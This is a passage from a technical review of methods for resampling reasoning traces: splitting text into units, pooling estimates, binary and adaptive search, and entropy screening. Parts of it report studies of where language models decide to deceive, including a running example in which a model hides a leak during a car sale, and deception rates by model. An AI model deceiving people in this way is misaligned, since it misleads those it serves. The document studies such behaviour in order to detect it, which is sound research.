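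These errors make the blocks' recall look lower than it is. A false cliff comes from an unlucky estimate at one position, and the edge of a block rarely falls there. If the blocks found none of the 207 deterministic cliffs, their recall on the remaining 502 was 57% at a block size of 4 and 49% at 32.

The precision figures are also too low, because they count every flagged block without a cliff as an error. Several small drops can add up to a large one, so such a block may correctly measure a real decline that no single token caused. At a block size of 32, noise can't explain many of these blocks. There are 32 times fewer comparisons than at the token level, so even if all 709 cliffs had been false alarms, noise would produce only about 22 among the blocks.

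### Why most studies use sentences

Cutting a trace after every sentence instead of every token greatly reduces the number of tokens that must be generated. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed average 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. With 100 continuations per prefix, cutting such a trace after every sentence takes about 30 million generated tokens, compared with 885 million for cutting after every token. Bigelow and colleagues used sentences for the reasoning model in *Forking Fast* for the same reason.

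A sentence also usually expresses a complete thought, so a researcher can describe what it does. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. They also filter out replacements that mean the same as the original, which requires a unit with its own meaning, such as "I'll check this with another method" rather than "the".

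Merrill and Srivastava tested whether people recognise the sentences that resampling picks out. They showed Mechanical Turk workers excerpts from 100 traces that ended in deception. Some excerpts stopped just before the detected sentence and others included it. Five workers per example predicted whether the model would act honestly or deceptively, or answered that it was unclear. By majority vote, predictions of deception rose from 26.1% to 78.7% once the detected sentence was included, and "unclear" fell from 73.9% to 21.3%.

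The paper doesn't describe a control that adds an ordinary sentence. Any additional sentence brings the reader closer to the model's decision, so some of the increase would probably have occurred whichever sentence was added. Adding a random sentence from a similar position in the trace would have shown how much.

A second test avoids this problem. Workers read a whole block of reasoning and marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. When a majority chose a sentence, it was the one resampling had detected 96.8% of the time. That figure excludes the 34% of responses that were "no clear decision yet", so people and resampling agreed on a sentence in roughly two thirds of the examples.

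This is good evidence that the detected sentences are meaningful to readers, but weaker evidence that they caused the outcome.

### Splitting the text

Splitting a trace into sentences by cutting after every full stop will break "e.g." and numbered lists. Okcu and colleagues cut at blank lines and after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space, with exceptions for decimals, coordinates, common abbreviations and numbered actions. They also merge very short pieces with a neighbour. These rules divided 2.37 million tokens of reasoning into 153,622 pieces averaging 15 tokens.

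Mathematical writing often introduces an equation with a colon and puts it on its own line. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that most of the literature starts a new step at every blank line, which would separate the equation from its introduction. Its own rule also requires sentence-ending punctuation before the blank line, which keeps the two together but also joins an equation without a full stop to the next paragraph. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses blank lines but acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate the convention.

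*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checked a rule-based splitter against a language model's division of 545 science traces. The splitter looks for transition words typical of the model under study. It matched the reference for 91.5% of the pieces, and nearly all its errors were failures to split. The check did not cover coding tasks, where this problem is likely to be worse. A forty-line function may contain no sentence-ending full stop, so a sentence splitter would treat it as one unit. Lines or statements are better units for code.

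*Reasoning Jury* warns that a language model used to split the trace may divide the same text differently each time and may alter the wording as it copies it. An altered prefix would ruin a resampling study, because the continuations would no longer start from the base trace. The splitting prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly, and a one-line program can check this.

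Cutting a trace can change its tokens even when the text is copied exactly. Many models have a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line. If the researcher cuts between the full stop and the blank line, the prefix ends in a token that the model did not generate in the base trace. Storing the original tokens and cutting only between them avoids this.

Sentences also vary greatly in length. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) splits traces into sentences and clauses. The median piece has 16 tokens, but one in twenty has 3 or fewer and one in twenty has 47 or more. Longer pieces tend to shift the outcome probability more. Because this probability has no expected drift, the shifts of successive tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. If all tokens had similar effects, a 47-token sentence would typically show a shift four times as large as a 3-token one. A finding that plans matter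 more than calculations could then partly reflect differences in sentence length, so it is worth comparing sentences of similar length.

### Matching the unit to the question

To measure the net influence of a passage, cut only at its two ends and spend the whole budget there.

Sentences are a suitable unit for finding where a decision happened, as are blocks of 16 to 32 tokens if the text is hard to split into sentences. A search that starts with wider gaps between resampling points can reduce the compute needed.

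To identify the exact token that triggered a change, a study can sample at every token within only those sentences that have already shown a large shift. With 200 continuations per prefix, this takes about 2.2 million tokens for one 20-token sentence in the middle of the car sale, compared with 144 million for the whole trace. It can miss a token whose effect is reversed before the sentence ends, so a study of such reversals has to sample more widely. In either case, the model's own token probabilities can reduce the number of positions that need sampling. A token with a probability above 99% can't have moved the outcome by more than 0.01, which rules out about two thirds of the candidates or more in the traces of Ko and colleagues before any sampling.

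## Pooling samples from neighbouring prefixes

Most tokens and sentences barely change the outcome probability, so a study can pool, or combine, samples from neighbouring prefixes. If p_k is almost the same at five consecutive sentences, 20 continuations from each of the five prefixes estimate it nearly as well as 100 from one prefix.

Shifts between neighbouring prefixes in a long trace should be small on average. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models, proves that the sum of squared shifts along a trace averages p_0(1 − p_0), where p_0 is the outcome probability at the bare prompt. This average can't exceed 0.25, however finely a researcher divides the trace. In a trace of 400 sentences, the typical (root-mean-square) shift per sentence is therefore at most √(0.25/400) = 0.025, while a shift measured with 50 continuations per prefix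 has a standard error of about 0.10. The limit also means that traces contain, on average, fewer than three shifts of 0.3. It applies to the average over everything the model might write, so a trace picked for its surprising ending can exceed it.

### A plateau and a jump

Suppose a researcher draws 20 continuations from each prefix in the car sale and estimates p_k for the middle of five neighbouring prefixes by averaging the results from all five. In the second column, the whole jump from 0.28 to 0.82 happens at sentence 34.

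| | Sentences 22 to 26 | Sentences 32 to 36 |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.27, 0.29, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 |
| True value at the middle prefix | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Average pooled estimate | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Bias | 0.01 | −0.22 |
| Standard error without pooling | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Standard error with pooling | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| Total error with pooling, √(bias² + variance) | 0.046 | 0.220 |

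On the plateau, pooling cuts the error by more than half, to the level that 94 continuations from the middle prefix alone would give. Across the jump, pooling makes the error two and a half times as large. More sampling would not help, because the bias would still be −0.22 with 20,000 continuations per prefix. Pooling also spreads the jump of 0.54 over five shifts of about 0.11 each, well below Merrill and Srivastava's threshold of 0.3. A researcher who knew where the jump was could pool only sentences 34 to 36, which would give a standard error of 0.050 and no bias.

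Pooling c similar prefixes reduces the total error as long as

bias² < (1 − 1/c) × p(1 − p) / n

Pooling five prefixes near p = 0.3 reduces mean squared error if the bias it introduces is below about 0.09 with 20 continuations per prefix, or about 0.03 with 200. Pooling therefore helps most in studies with few continuations per prefix.

### Forking Paths Analysis

The best-tested pooling method grew out of Forking Paths Analysis, the branching design that Bigelow and colleagues introduced in 2024 to find out whether a single token can redirect a model's answer. It continues every next token with a probability of at least 5% and weights the results by those probabilities. Ordinary sampling has an extra source of noise, because it also leaves the next token to chance. If w is a token's probability and p_w the outcome probability after it, the variance per continuation splits into two parts:

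p(1 − p) = Σ w × p_w(1 − p_w) + Σ w × (p_w − p)²

The second part comes from which token the model happens to draw, and branching removes it. Giving every branch the same number of continuations can still waste samples on unlikely tokens. Dividing the same total in proportion to the weights avoids this and, apart from rounding, is never less precise than ordinary sampling.

The 5% cutoff can introduce a bias. In one physics question from the 2024 study, the first digit of the model's answer had a 54% probability of being "9" and a 29% probability of being "8". Suppose that digit determines the answer and the remaining 17% is spread over tokens below the cutoff. Rescaling the two kept weights to add up to 1 would give the answer starting with "9" a probability of 0.65. The true value could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.71, depending on where the dropped tokens lead, and drawing more continuations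 per branch would not narrow that range.

To find abrupt changes, the 2024 study measured each answer distribution's distance from the distribution at the start of the trace. It then fitted straight lines to stretches of this series and compared models with and without breaks. In six of the seven tasks, fewer than half of the traces had a detectable break. The share ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names. In one trace about an American actress, the distribution held steady, with the correct answer, Robin Tunney, in the lead, until the model wrote the name Mia Sara. The distribution then collapsed onto that wrong answer.

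Measuring how far the answer distribution is from its starting point can miss a change, because the series stays flat if the distribution moves between two points equally far from the start. The 2024 study also used the breaks only to locate forks, where the answer distribution changes sharply, and did not use the stretches between them to improve the estimates.

### The *Forking Fast* estimator

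*Forking Fast* works with the answer counts themselves and pools them between the breaks. It has three steps.

It starts by dividing the trace into segments with an algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time). PELT looks for the set of breaks with the lowest total of

Σ cost of each segment + penalty × number of breaks

The cost measures how badly a single answer distribution fits all the counts in a segment. If answer a occurs C_a times among the segment's C continuations, the cost is −Σ_a C_a × ln(C_a / C). Adding breaks never worsens the fit, so the penalty keeps the algorithm from treating every small fluctuation as a fork. PELT finds the best set of breaks without trying every possible set, because it drops a candidate position for the latest break once that position can no longer be part of the best solution.

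In the car sale, suppose 6, 5, 16, 17 and 16 of 20 continuations hide the leak at sentences 32 to 36. Treated as one segment, these counts have a negative log-likelihood of 67.3. A break between sentences 33 and 34 lowers it by 15.2, to 52.1. Another break between sentences 32 and 33 would lower it by only 0.06. With a penalty of 5 per break, PELT would keep only the first break.

The second step pools counts within each segment, giving nearby prefixes more weight. A prefix at distance d has weight exp(−d²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall off. The estimate comes from a Dirichlet distribution defined by the weighted counts, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two answers. With a bandwidth of one sentence, the weights for estimating sentence 34 are 1 for itself, 0.61 for sentence 35 and 0.14 for sentence 36. Sentence 33 is closer than sentence 36 but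 gets no weight because it lies across the break. Ignoring the small effect of the prior, the estimate is 0.82, about as precise as one from 44 continuations instead of 20.

The third step chooses the penalty, the bandwidth and the cost function by cross-validation. With 20 samples per branch, the method divides them into five groups of four, fits the curve to four of the groups and checks how well it predicts the fifth. It repeats this for each group and each combination of settings. Cross-validation needs no extra samples or high-precision reference.

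Anyone reimplementing the method should check which cost function runs. Bigelow and colleagues found that ruptures, a widely used Python library for change-point detection, silently replaces some custom cost functions with least squares, which can change the breaks it returns. In their own tests, the choice of cost function made little difference to the final curve.

### How many samples pooling replaces

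Bigelow and colleagues developed the method on two questions and then evaluated it on tinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice exam questions. They used the two 8-billion-parameter models and the reference of 200 samples per branch described earlier. They measured error as total variation distance, averaged over positions.

The table shows how many times more samples an unpooled study would need for the same accuracy. The numbers in brackets are the equivalent unpooled sample counts, so 5 samples with a multiplier of 5.0 are equivalent to 25 unpooled samples.

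| Model and spacing | n = 5 | n = 30 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, every 4 tokens | 5.0 (25) | 3.3 (99) | 1.0 (100) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, every token | 22.1 (110) | 7.3 (219) | 1.6 (160) |
| Distilled reasoning model, every sentence | 4.9 (25) | 3.1 (93) | 1.1 (110) |

The multipliers fall as n rises, as the inequality above predicts, but they are rough. Taken literally, the second row implies that 30 samples per branch are worth more than 100, yet the paper reports that the pooled error above the reference's own noise fell steadily, from 0.0265 at n = 5 to 0.0056 at n = 100. The reference has only 200 samples, so it probably can't separate estimates this close to its own precision.

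Pooling still saves many tokens in small and medium studies. Sampling an 8,000-token trace after every sentence with 100 continuations per prefix takes 160 million tokens. If the result for the reasoning model carried over, 30 continuations per prefix with pooling would give about the same average accuracy and take 48 million tokens.

### Spacing and sample count

Without pooling, wider spacing between cuts gave more accuracy per token. The spacing doesn't change the sampling noise in each estimate, and linear interpolation between two points on a plateau adds little error. A researcher who cuts at every eighth token instead of every token can sample eight times as many continuations at each cut with the same token budget.

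Pooling removes most of this advantage. On a plateau of 40 tokens, a researcher can draw 5 continuations at every token or 20 at every fourth token. Both give 200 continuations, and the pooled estimate is about equally precise either way. Bigelow and colleagues found that changing the spacing had roughly the same effect on the balance between compute and accuracy as changing the sample count.

Spacing matters more near forks. The paper defines a fork region as the positions within 10 tokens of a large change. With 30 samples per branch, the error in these regions rose from 0.067 at a spacing of 4 tokens to 0.094 at 8 and 0.159 at 16. It levelled off near 0.16 at wider spacings, according to the paper because they miss the fork altogether. A 21-token region contains five or six sampled prefixes at a spacing of 4, but only one or two at a spacing of 16. For a pooled study with a fixed budget,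 it therefore makes sense to draw fewer continuations at more prefixes, as long as the server caches the shared text.

### Failures at large forks

Pooling was less helpful near forks where the outcome changed more. Near forks with a change of at least 0.10, the pooled estimates were more accurate than the raw ones. At a threshold of 0.15, which 35 questions reached, they were no more accurate, and at 0.20, which 21 questions reached, they were marginally less accurate.

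This is a serious limitation for safety research, which often looks for these large changes. One likely cause is a misplaced break, which produces a larger error when the jump is larger. If PELT put the car sale's break one sentence late, sentence 34 would join the earlier plateau and its estimate would fall from 0.82 to somewhere between the two levels.

The method's uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. On the development questions, its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals would have to be roughly 1.8 to 2.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. Much of the shortfall probably arises because the Dirichlet distribution is calculated as if all the pooled samples came from one distribution and the breaks were known. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using only the point estimates.

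The usual significance test for a shift doesn't work on a pooled curve, because neighbouring estimates share many continuations. A pooled curve can suggest where a fork is, but confirming it requires fresh, unpooled samples from both sides.

All these results come from multiple-choice questions with short continuations. Nobody has yet shown that the same plateaus appear in larger models, open-ended tasks or long agent traces. The assumption seems most doubtful where neighbouring cuts are a thousand tokens apart.

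### Average error and missed tokens

The finding that wide spacing reduces accuracy only slightly does not necessarily conflict with the block-size test, in which Ko and colleagues recovered at most 41% of their cliff tokens. The finding is based on average curve error, which counts every position equally, whereas the block-size test measured recall, which counts only cliffs.

Suppose a 400-token trace stays at 0.60 except for two tokens where the probability dips to 0.30. Sampling every 16 tokens would probably miss both, so recall would be zero, but missing them would add only 2 × 0.30 / 400 = 0.0015 to the average error. Sampling noise with 30 continuations per prefix adds about 0.07. Even a lasting jump of 0.54 in the middle of a 16-token gap adds only about 0.005, although the researcher would not know which token caused it.

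Bigelow and colleagues saw the same thing when they removed parts of their method. Pooling without first finding breaks kept 93% to 96% of the improvement in average error but blurred the forks. In one trace from the reasoning model, the error was 0.272 without the breaks and 0.009 with them. An average over all positions can therefore make a method look good even if it fails at the few positions a researcher cares about.

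Pooling can't make up for having too few samples at a brief dip. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.35 for two tokens, treating them as a separate segment lowers the PELT cost by about 16 with 64 continuations per token, but by only 1.3 with 5. The dip needs a break on each side, so with a penalty of 5 per break, the reduction must exceed 10. PELT would therefore find the dip with 64 continuations per token but miss it with 5. The pooled curve is unsuitable for studying single-token triggers.

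### Combining each step with the next

A simpler form of pooling comes from work on process verifiers, which are models trained to score partial solutions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, start with 8 continuations per step and replace some of the resulting labels with a mixture of two neighbouring estimates:

combined estimate = c × p̂_k + (1 − c) × p̂_(k+1)

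The outcome probability has no expected drift, so averaged over everything the model might write next, p_(k+1) equals p_k and the mixture is unbiased. Its variance is

c² × p_k(1 − p_k)/n + (1 − c)² × [average of p_(k+1)(1 − p_(k+1))/n + variance of p_(k+1)]

The last term is the real variation between possible next steps. If p_k is 0.5 and the next step typically moves it by 0.1, the best choice of c is about 0.56, and 8 continuations per step then give estimates about as precise as 14 would without mixing. The gain was smaller in a simulation by Sun and colleagues, where 8 continuations with mixing were about as good as 10 without. Their method mixes two estimates only if mixing is predicted to reduce the variance.

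Mixing improved the trained verifiers unevenly. When a verifier based on DeepSeekMath chose the best of 32 solutions to MATH-500 problems, mixing raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8%. For a verifier based on Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy was 29.0% with or without mixing.

The estimator is much less suitable for analysing a single base trace, where the next step is fixed and the mixture therefore has a bias of (1 − c) times the shift. With c = 0.56, the car sale's jump of 0.54 at sentence 34 would appear as rises of 0.24 at sentence 33 and 0.30 at sentence 34. Such errors can average out over a training set of 180,000 solutions, but not in a study of one trace.

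The method also assumes that the probabilities after different next steps follow a bell curve. Sun and colleagues checked this on five questions, after excluding problems whose first step always or never led to a correct answer. Their plots were roughly bell-shaped, but the probabilities at a fork need not follow that shape. In the car sale, for example, the probability after sentence 30 becomes either 0.82 or 0.10, depending on the passage that comes next.

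Yang and colleagues pool over a whole tree of continuations instead of two neighbouring steps. Their smoother lets the probability change more where it is near one half and less where it is near 0 or 1. On 128 trees, with 256 continuations per node as the reference, its mean squared error was 0.0138, compared with 0.0241 for simple averages. Among true shifts of at least 0.05, the share estimated with the wrong sign fell from 24.8% to 8.9%. A version that allowed equal changes everywhere had a mean squared error of 0.0189 and a wrong-sign share of 15.2%.

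The same calculation could be applied along a single base trace, but Yang and colleagues tested it only for training on problems with checkable answers. Its main assumption could distort estimates of rare deception. The smoother allows for almost no change when the probability is near zero, so if a sentence raised the chance of a lie from 0.02 to 0.27, the smoother would shrink that rise more than an equal one starting near one half.

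## Choosing adaptively which prefixes to sample

Many researchers need to find only the few places where the curve jumps. They can choose prefixes adaptively, using the first estimates to decide where to sample next. Most of the trace then needs no continuations, because large shifts can't be common.

### Why large shifts are rare

The limit of fewer than three shifts of 0.3 per trace on average, given in the section on pooling, follows from the result of Zhou and colleagues that the outcome probability has no expected drift. Let p_0 be the outcome probability at the bare prompt, and let p_T be its value at the end of the trace, which is 1 if the trace ended in the outcome and 0 if it did not. The difference between them is the sum of all the shifts:

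p_T − p_0 = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_m

Squaring the right side gives the square of every shift, plus products of different shifts. The products average zero. By the time the model writes passage k, every earlier shift is a fixed number, and Δ_k averages zero whatever that number is. This leaves

average of (p_T − p_0)² = average of (Δ_1² + Δ_2² + … + Δ_m²)

A trace ends in the outcome with probability p_0, so the left side is the variance of one yes-or-no draw, p_0(1 − p_0). Each shift of size d or more adds at least d² to the right side. Therefore

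expected number of shifts of size d or more ≤ p_0(1 − p_0) / d²

For d = 0.3, this is at most 0.25 / 0.09, or about 2.8, however long the trace is. For d = 0.1, it is at most 25.

The same identity holds between any two points of a trace. Economists use it to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) states that expected belief movement (the sum of squared changes) equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). In the car sale, p is 0.96 at sentence 50, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.038. Fresh continuations from there contain at most 0.43 shifts of 0.3 or more on average, so a search can usually skip the end of the trace.

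The limit applies to the average over traces that the model samples with the same settings as the continuations. It does not cover the base traces in *Forking Fast*, which Bigelow and colleagues generated greedily.

The limit on the average number of large shifts per trace also changes when a researcher picks traces by how they ended. Traces that end in the outcome make up a share p_0 of all traces. Even if they contained every large shift, their average could not exceed the general limit divided by p_0, which is (1 − p_0)/d². For traces that end without the outcome, the limit is p_0/d².

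| p_0 | All traces | Traces ending in the outcome | Traces ending otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.2 |

The figures are upper bounds on the average number of shifts of 0.3 or more per trace. Real averages are probably much lower, because small shifts also use up some of the total. Still, traces that end in rare lies should contain more large shifts than traces of typical behavior, because the probability of lying has to rise nearly all the way from 0 to 1.

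### Binary search

Suppose a trace has 64 sentences, and the outcome probability is below 0.5 up to some sentence and above 0.5 from then on. Binary search finds that sentence with six prefixes instead of 64. It samples at the middle of the trace, keeps the half that must contain the crossing, and repeats until one sentence is left.

In the car sale, where the probability jumps from 0.28 to 0.82 at sentence 34, the search would sample after sentences 30, 45, 37, 33, 35 and 34. With 50 continuations per prefix, this takes about 146,000 tokens, compared with 1.8 million for sampling after every sentence.

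Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used binary search to label training data for process reward models. Their method, OmegaPRM, looks for the first error in a wrong solution. It draws eight continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise it searches the first half. The search divides a solution into about 16 pieces, so it needs four tests, or 32 continuations, instead of the 128 needed to test every piece.

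Using the same compute, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels with OmegaPRM and 200,000 by testing every step, a 75-fold gain. OmegaPRM's binary search alone reduces the number of tests fourfold, so most of the gain presumably came from the fact that it also stores the continuations and starts new searches from them.

The rule that one success in eight is enough makes OmegaPRM unsuitable for measuring probabilities. A prefix from which the model succeeds one time in ten has a 43% chance of producing no success in eight tries, and the method would then place the error too early. Bulut criticises such labelling schemes for assuming that the success rate changes only once, from high to low. In 148 cases where a small model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts, Bulut drew four more. In 58% of these cases, the model again succeeded one to three times, so it could solve many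 of these problems only some of the time.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, uses a more general search called *pivotal token search*. It compares the success probability at the two ends of a segment. If they differ by at least a threshold, it splits the segment in two and repeats the comparison on each half, down to single tokens. A token is "pivotal" if the success probability changes by at least the threshold across it. Unlike a search for one crossing, this method can find several shifts in the same trace.

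The limit on large shifts also keeps this search small. Whatever the segment length, the segments form a division of the trace, so on average at most 2.8 of them can differ by 0.3 or more from end to end. A trace of 1,024 tokens has ten levels of splitting, so the search samples at most about 28 midpoints on average, plus the two ends. (This assumes exact probabilities and traces that nobody picked by their ending.)

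The report uses only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or hard ones. The formula supports this choice. With a threshold of 0.2, the average number of pivotal tokens per trace is at most four when p_0 is 0.2, but at most about 0.5 when p_0 is 0.02.

Pivotal token search finds every pivotal token only if the success probability moves mostly in one direction, as the report acknowledges. It would never search within sentence 44 of the car sale, where the probability fell by 0.40 and then recovered.

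### Search followed by refinement

Merrill and Srivastava combine a search for one crossing with a second stage that looks for the steepest rise. For a deceptive trace, the procedure is:

1. Use binary search to find the earliest prefix from which more than half of the continuations are deceptive, drawing 50 continuations from each prefix tested.
2. Put all the prefixes sampled so far in order, and compute the rise in the estimate from each one to the next.
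3. Take the interval with the largest rise and sample at its midpoint.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been eight rounds.

The second stage matters when the largest rise is not the one that crosses one half. A trace might jump from 0.05 to 0.45 early and then rise slowly past 0.50. Merrill and Srivastava fixed the number of rounds because a rule that stopped when the remaining rises looked small would depend partly on noise.

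Binary search takes about six prefixes for traces that average 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model. The eight rounds of refinement bring the total to about 14, which agrees with the reported average of 14 to 15. The procedure therefore samples at between a fifth and a third of the sentences.

The paper does not say what happens when the largest rise is between two neighbouring sentences, with no midpoint left to sample. This is often the case, because binary search ends with two neighbouring sentences. The procedure presumably moves on to the next largest rise. The paper also does not say whether the bare prompt and the end of the trace count as sampled prefixes in step 2, which could matter a good deal. If a trace starts at 0.60 and jumps to 0.95 at sentence 45 of 60, the search finds 0.60 at the midpoint and moves towards the beginning. No later step samples the second half unless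 the end of the trace is in the set. Including the end requires no sampling, because its outcome is already known.

### How often and where deceptive shifts occurred

Merrill and Srivastava applied this procedure to about 12,500 deceptive and 12,500 honest traces per model. The table shows how many of these traces contained a shift of more than 0.3 (their threshold) towards the way the trace ended. The location is the average position of the first such shift, as a share of the reasoning.

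| Model | Deceptive traces with a shift | Location | Honest traces with a shift | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The models with the fewest shifts in deceptive traces have the most in honest ones, so GPT-OSS-20B's low share in deceptive traces may not mean that it rarely makes a sudden decision to deceive. The contrast is sharper within single scenarios. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the maze game, the share of traces with a shift is 81.8% for deceptive traces and 1.6% for honest ones. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B in a job negotiation, it is 4.1% for deceptive traces and 71.0% for honest ones.

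The simplest explanation is that these cases differ in p_0. If a model starts with a 0.9 probability of deceiving, that probability rises by only 0.1 overall in a deceptive trace but falls by 0.9 in an honest one. The frequencies may therefore reflect what a model does by default more than how abruptly it decides. Estimates from early prefixes in the released corpus could test this.

Adaptive sampling lowers the measured frequency of shifts by missing those in stretches it never samples, but it also raises the frequency by repeatedly returning to the largest observed rise, which favours overestimates. Merrill and Srivastava's test of sample counts doesn't show which effect is larger, because it sampled after every sentence. Running the adaptive procedure on those fully sampled traces would show how many shifts it misses and would require no new continuations.

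If the estimates are exact, the only mistake the search can make about location is to report a later crossing of one half instead of the first. Suppose the probability rises above one half at sentence 10, falls back at sentence 20 and rises again at sentence 40. The search finds a low value at sentence 30, discards everything before it and reports sentence 40. Such mistakes may have pushed the average locations later.

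Even taken at face value, averages of 57% to 67% are not very late, since shifts spread evenly over the reasoning would average 50%. Okcu and colleagues found that their grid-world model typically settled on its move around the middle of its reasoning. The comparison is rough because they used forced answers. The median position was 32% in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% in the longest, which suggests that an average over traces of very different lengths can hide large differences between short and long ones.

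### Misjudged prefixes

Each step of a binary search relies on the estimate being on the correct side of one half. With 50 continuations, the estimate falls on the wrong side about 0.1% of the time when the prefix's true value is 0.30, 6% of the time when it is 0.40, and about 20% of the time when it is 0.45.

On a steep curve, few prefixes lie close to one half, so the search rarely misjudges which side a prefix is on. Mistakes are more likely on a plateau just below one half. Suppose a 60-sentence trace stays at 0.45 from sentence 10 to 45 and then jumps to 0.90. The search has to place both sentence 30 and sentence 45 below one half, and the chance of getting both right is about 65%. After a mistake, it never returns to the part of the trace it discarded, so it reports a crossing somewhere before the jump. A refinement stage that includes the end of the trace would probably still find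 the jump, because the rise from 0.45 to 1 would stand out.

Statisticians have studied this problem as *noisy binary search*. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) analyses a version with a row of coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before. The task is to find where the chance of heads passes a target. The number of flips needed grows with the logarithm of the number of coins and with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error around the target.

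The simplest method is an ordinary binary search with enough continuations sampled at each step. For 64 prefixes, if every tested prefix is at least 0.1 away from one half, keeping the total risk of choosing the wrong half at any step below 5% takes about 140 continuations at each of the six tested prefixes, or about 840 in all. A Bayesian method can do better. It gives every position a probability of being the crossing, samples one continuation at the median, updates all the probabilities and repeats. An unlucky result lowers the probability of the true position, but later results can raise it again.

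Gretta and Price's version of this method beat plain repetition in experiments with a margin of 0.1 and at least 1,000 positions. At a billion positions, it needed 2.3 times fewer samples. Two older algorithms, with better theoretical guarantees than plain repetition, did worse than it at every practical size. For a trace of a few hundred sentences, repetition is therefore hard to beat, especially since updating after every continuation prevents the server from running them in large batches. (The next section covers rules that draw extra continuations only where an estimate is close to the threshold.)

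### Curves that cross more than once

All these methods assume that the probability moves in one direction, but in reasoning traces it often doesn't. Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff in 358 traces. Of these, 47.2% had several cliffs, and 32.4% still ended in the correct answer, so the probability must have recovered in those traces. Some of the cliffs were probably noise, so the true share of traces with several is probably lower. But Bachmann and colleagues, who used 128 continuations per prefix, also found sharp drops in 5% to 41% of the traces that solved AIME problems, depending on the model.

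A simple way to handle several shifts is to start with a coarse grid and bisect only the intervals whose ends differ clearly. In the car sale, a researcher could sample after every eighth sentence, notice the rise between sentences 32 and 40, and then sample after sentences 36, 34 and 33. This takes ten prefixes and about 273,000 tokens, nearly twice as many tokens as the binary search uses, but the grid has at least one prefix inside any rise or dip that lasts eight sentences.

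Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, analyse a more systematic version for curves made of flat pieces. Their algorithm compares the ends of intervals at many lengths, from halves of the curve downwards, and keeps the shortest ones with a clear difference. It then runs a binary search inside each. Detecting the changes takes a number of samples proportional to

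1 / (s × Δ²)

where Δ is the size of the jump and s is the distance to the nearest other jump, as a share of the whole curve. A dip of 0.3 that lasts two sentences out of 60 therefore takes about ten times as many samples to detect as one that lasts twenty. Graf and Thuot also prove that no method can do substantially better in general, because any method has to sample inside the dip before it can know that the dip exists. Once the algorithm has detected a change, locating it more precisely adds little, since the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

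### Cheaper places to cut

Binary search minimises the number of prefixes but not the number of tokens, because continuations from early in the trace are longer. If the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere, the best first cut for reducing total tokens is about 62% of the way through, rather than at the midpoint. But this saves only around 1% of the tokens over the whole search, because most of the tests happen close to the crossing wherever the search starts.

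Searching backwards from the end of the trace saves many more tokens when the shift is late. The researcher samples from the prefix that stops 20 tokens before the end, then 40, 80, 160 and so on, until the estimate falls below one half, and then bisects the last interval. In an 8,000-token trace with a crossing 450 tokens before the end, this takes about 3,000 tokens per continuation drawn at each prefix, compared with about 9,500 for ordinary binary search at the same precision. If the curve crosses one half more than once, the backward search tends to find the last crossing instead of the first, which may be more useful for determining when the outcome became settled.

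### Screening by token entropy

The base trace itself contains information about where to look. At each position, the model's next-token distribution has an entropy:

H = −Σ_v q(v) × ln q(v)

where q(v) is the probability of token v. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it becomes less certain. Computing it for every position takes one pass over the trace and no continuations. A token-level study could then sample only where the entropy is high.

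Ko and colleagues count a token as nearly certain if it was the model's first choice and the entropy was below 0.056, which guarantees a probability above 99%. Skipping these tokens would reduce the number of positions to sample by a factor of about 2.8 to 4.5. It would also miss the cliffs that fall on them, which make up 9% to 48% of all cliffs, depending on the model. Nearly all of those are false alarms, because tokens this predictable hardly change the outcome probability.

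A stricter screen would sample only at tokens that were not the model's first choice. Such tokens at higher-entropy positions make up 2.5% to 4.8% of all tokens but account for 18% to 62% of the cliffs, or between a third and two thirds if cliffs at nearly certain positions are excluded. A researcher could use this screen to find many examples of harmful tokens while sampling only a small part of the trace. It would be a poor way to count harmful tokens, because it misses every case where the model's first choice was the harmful one.

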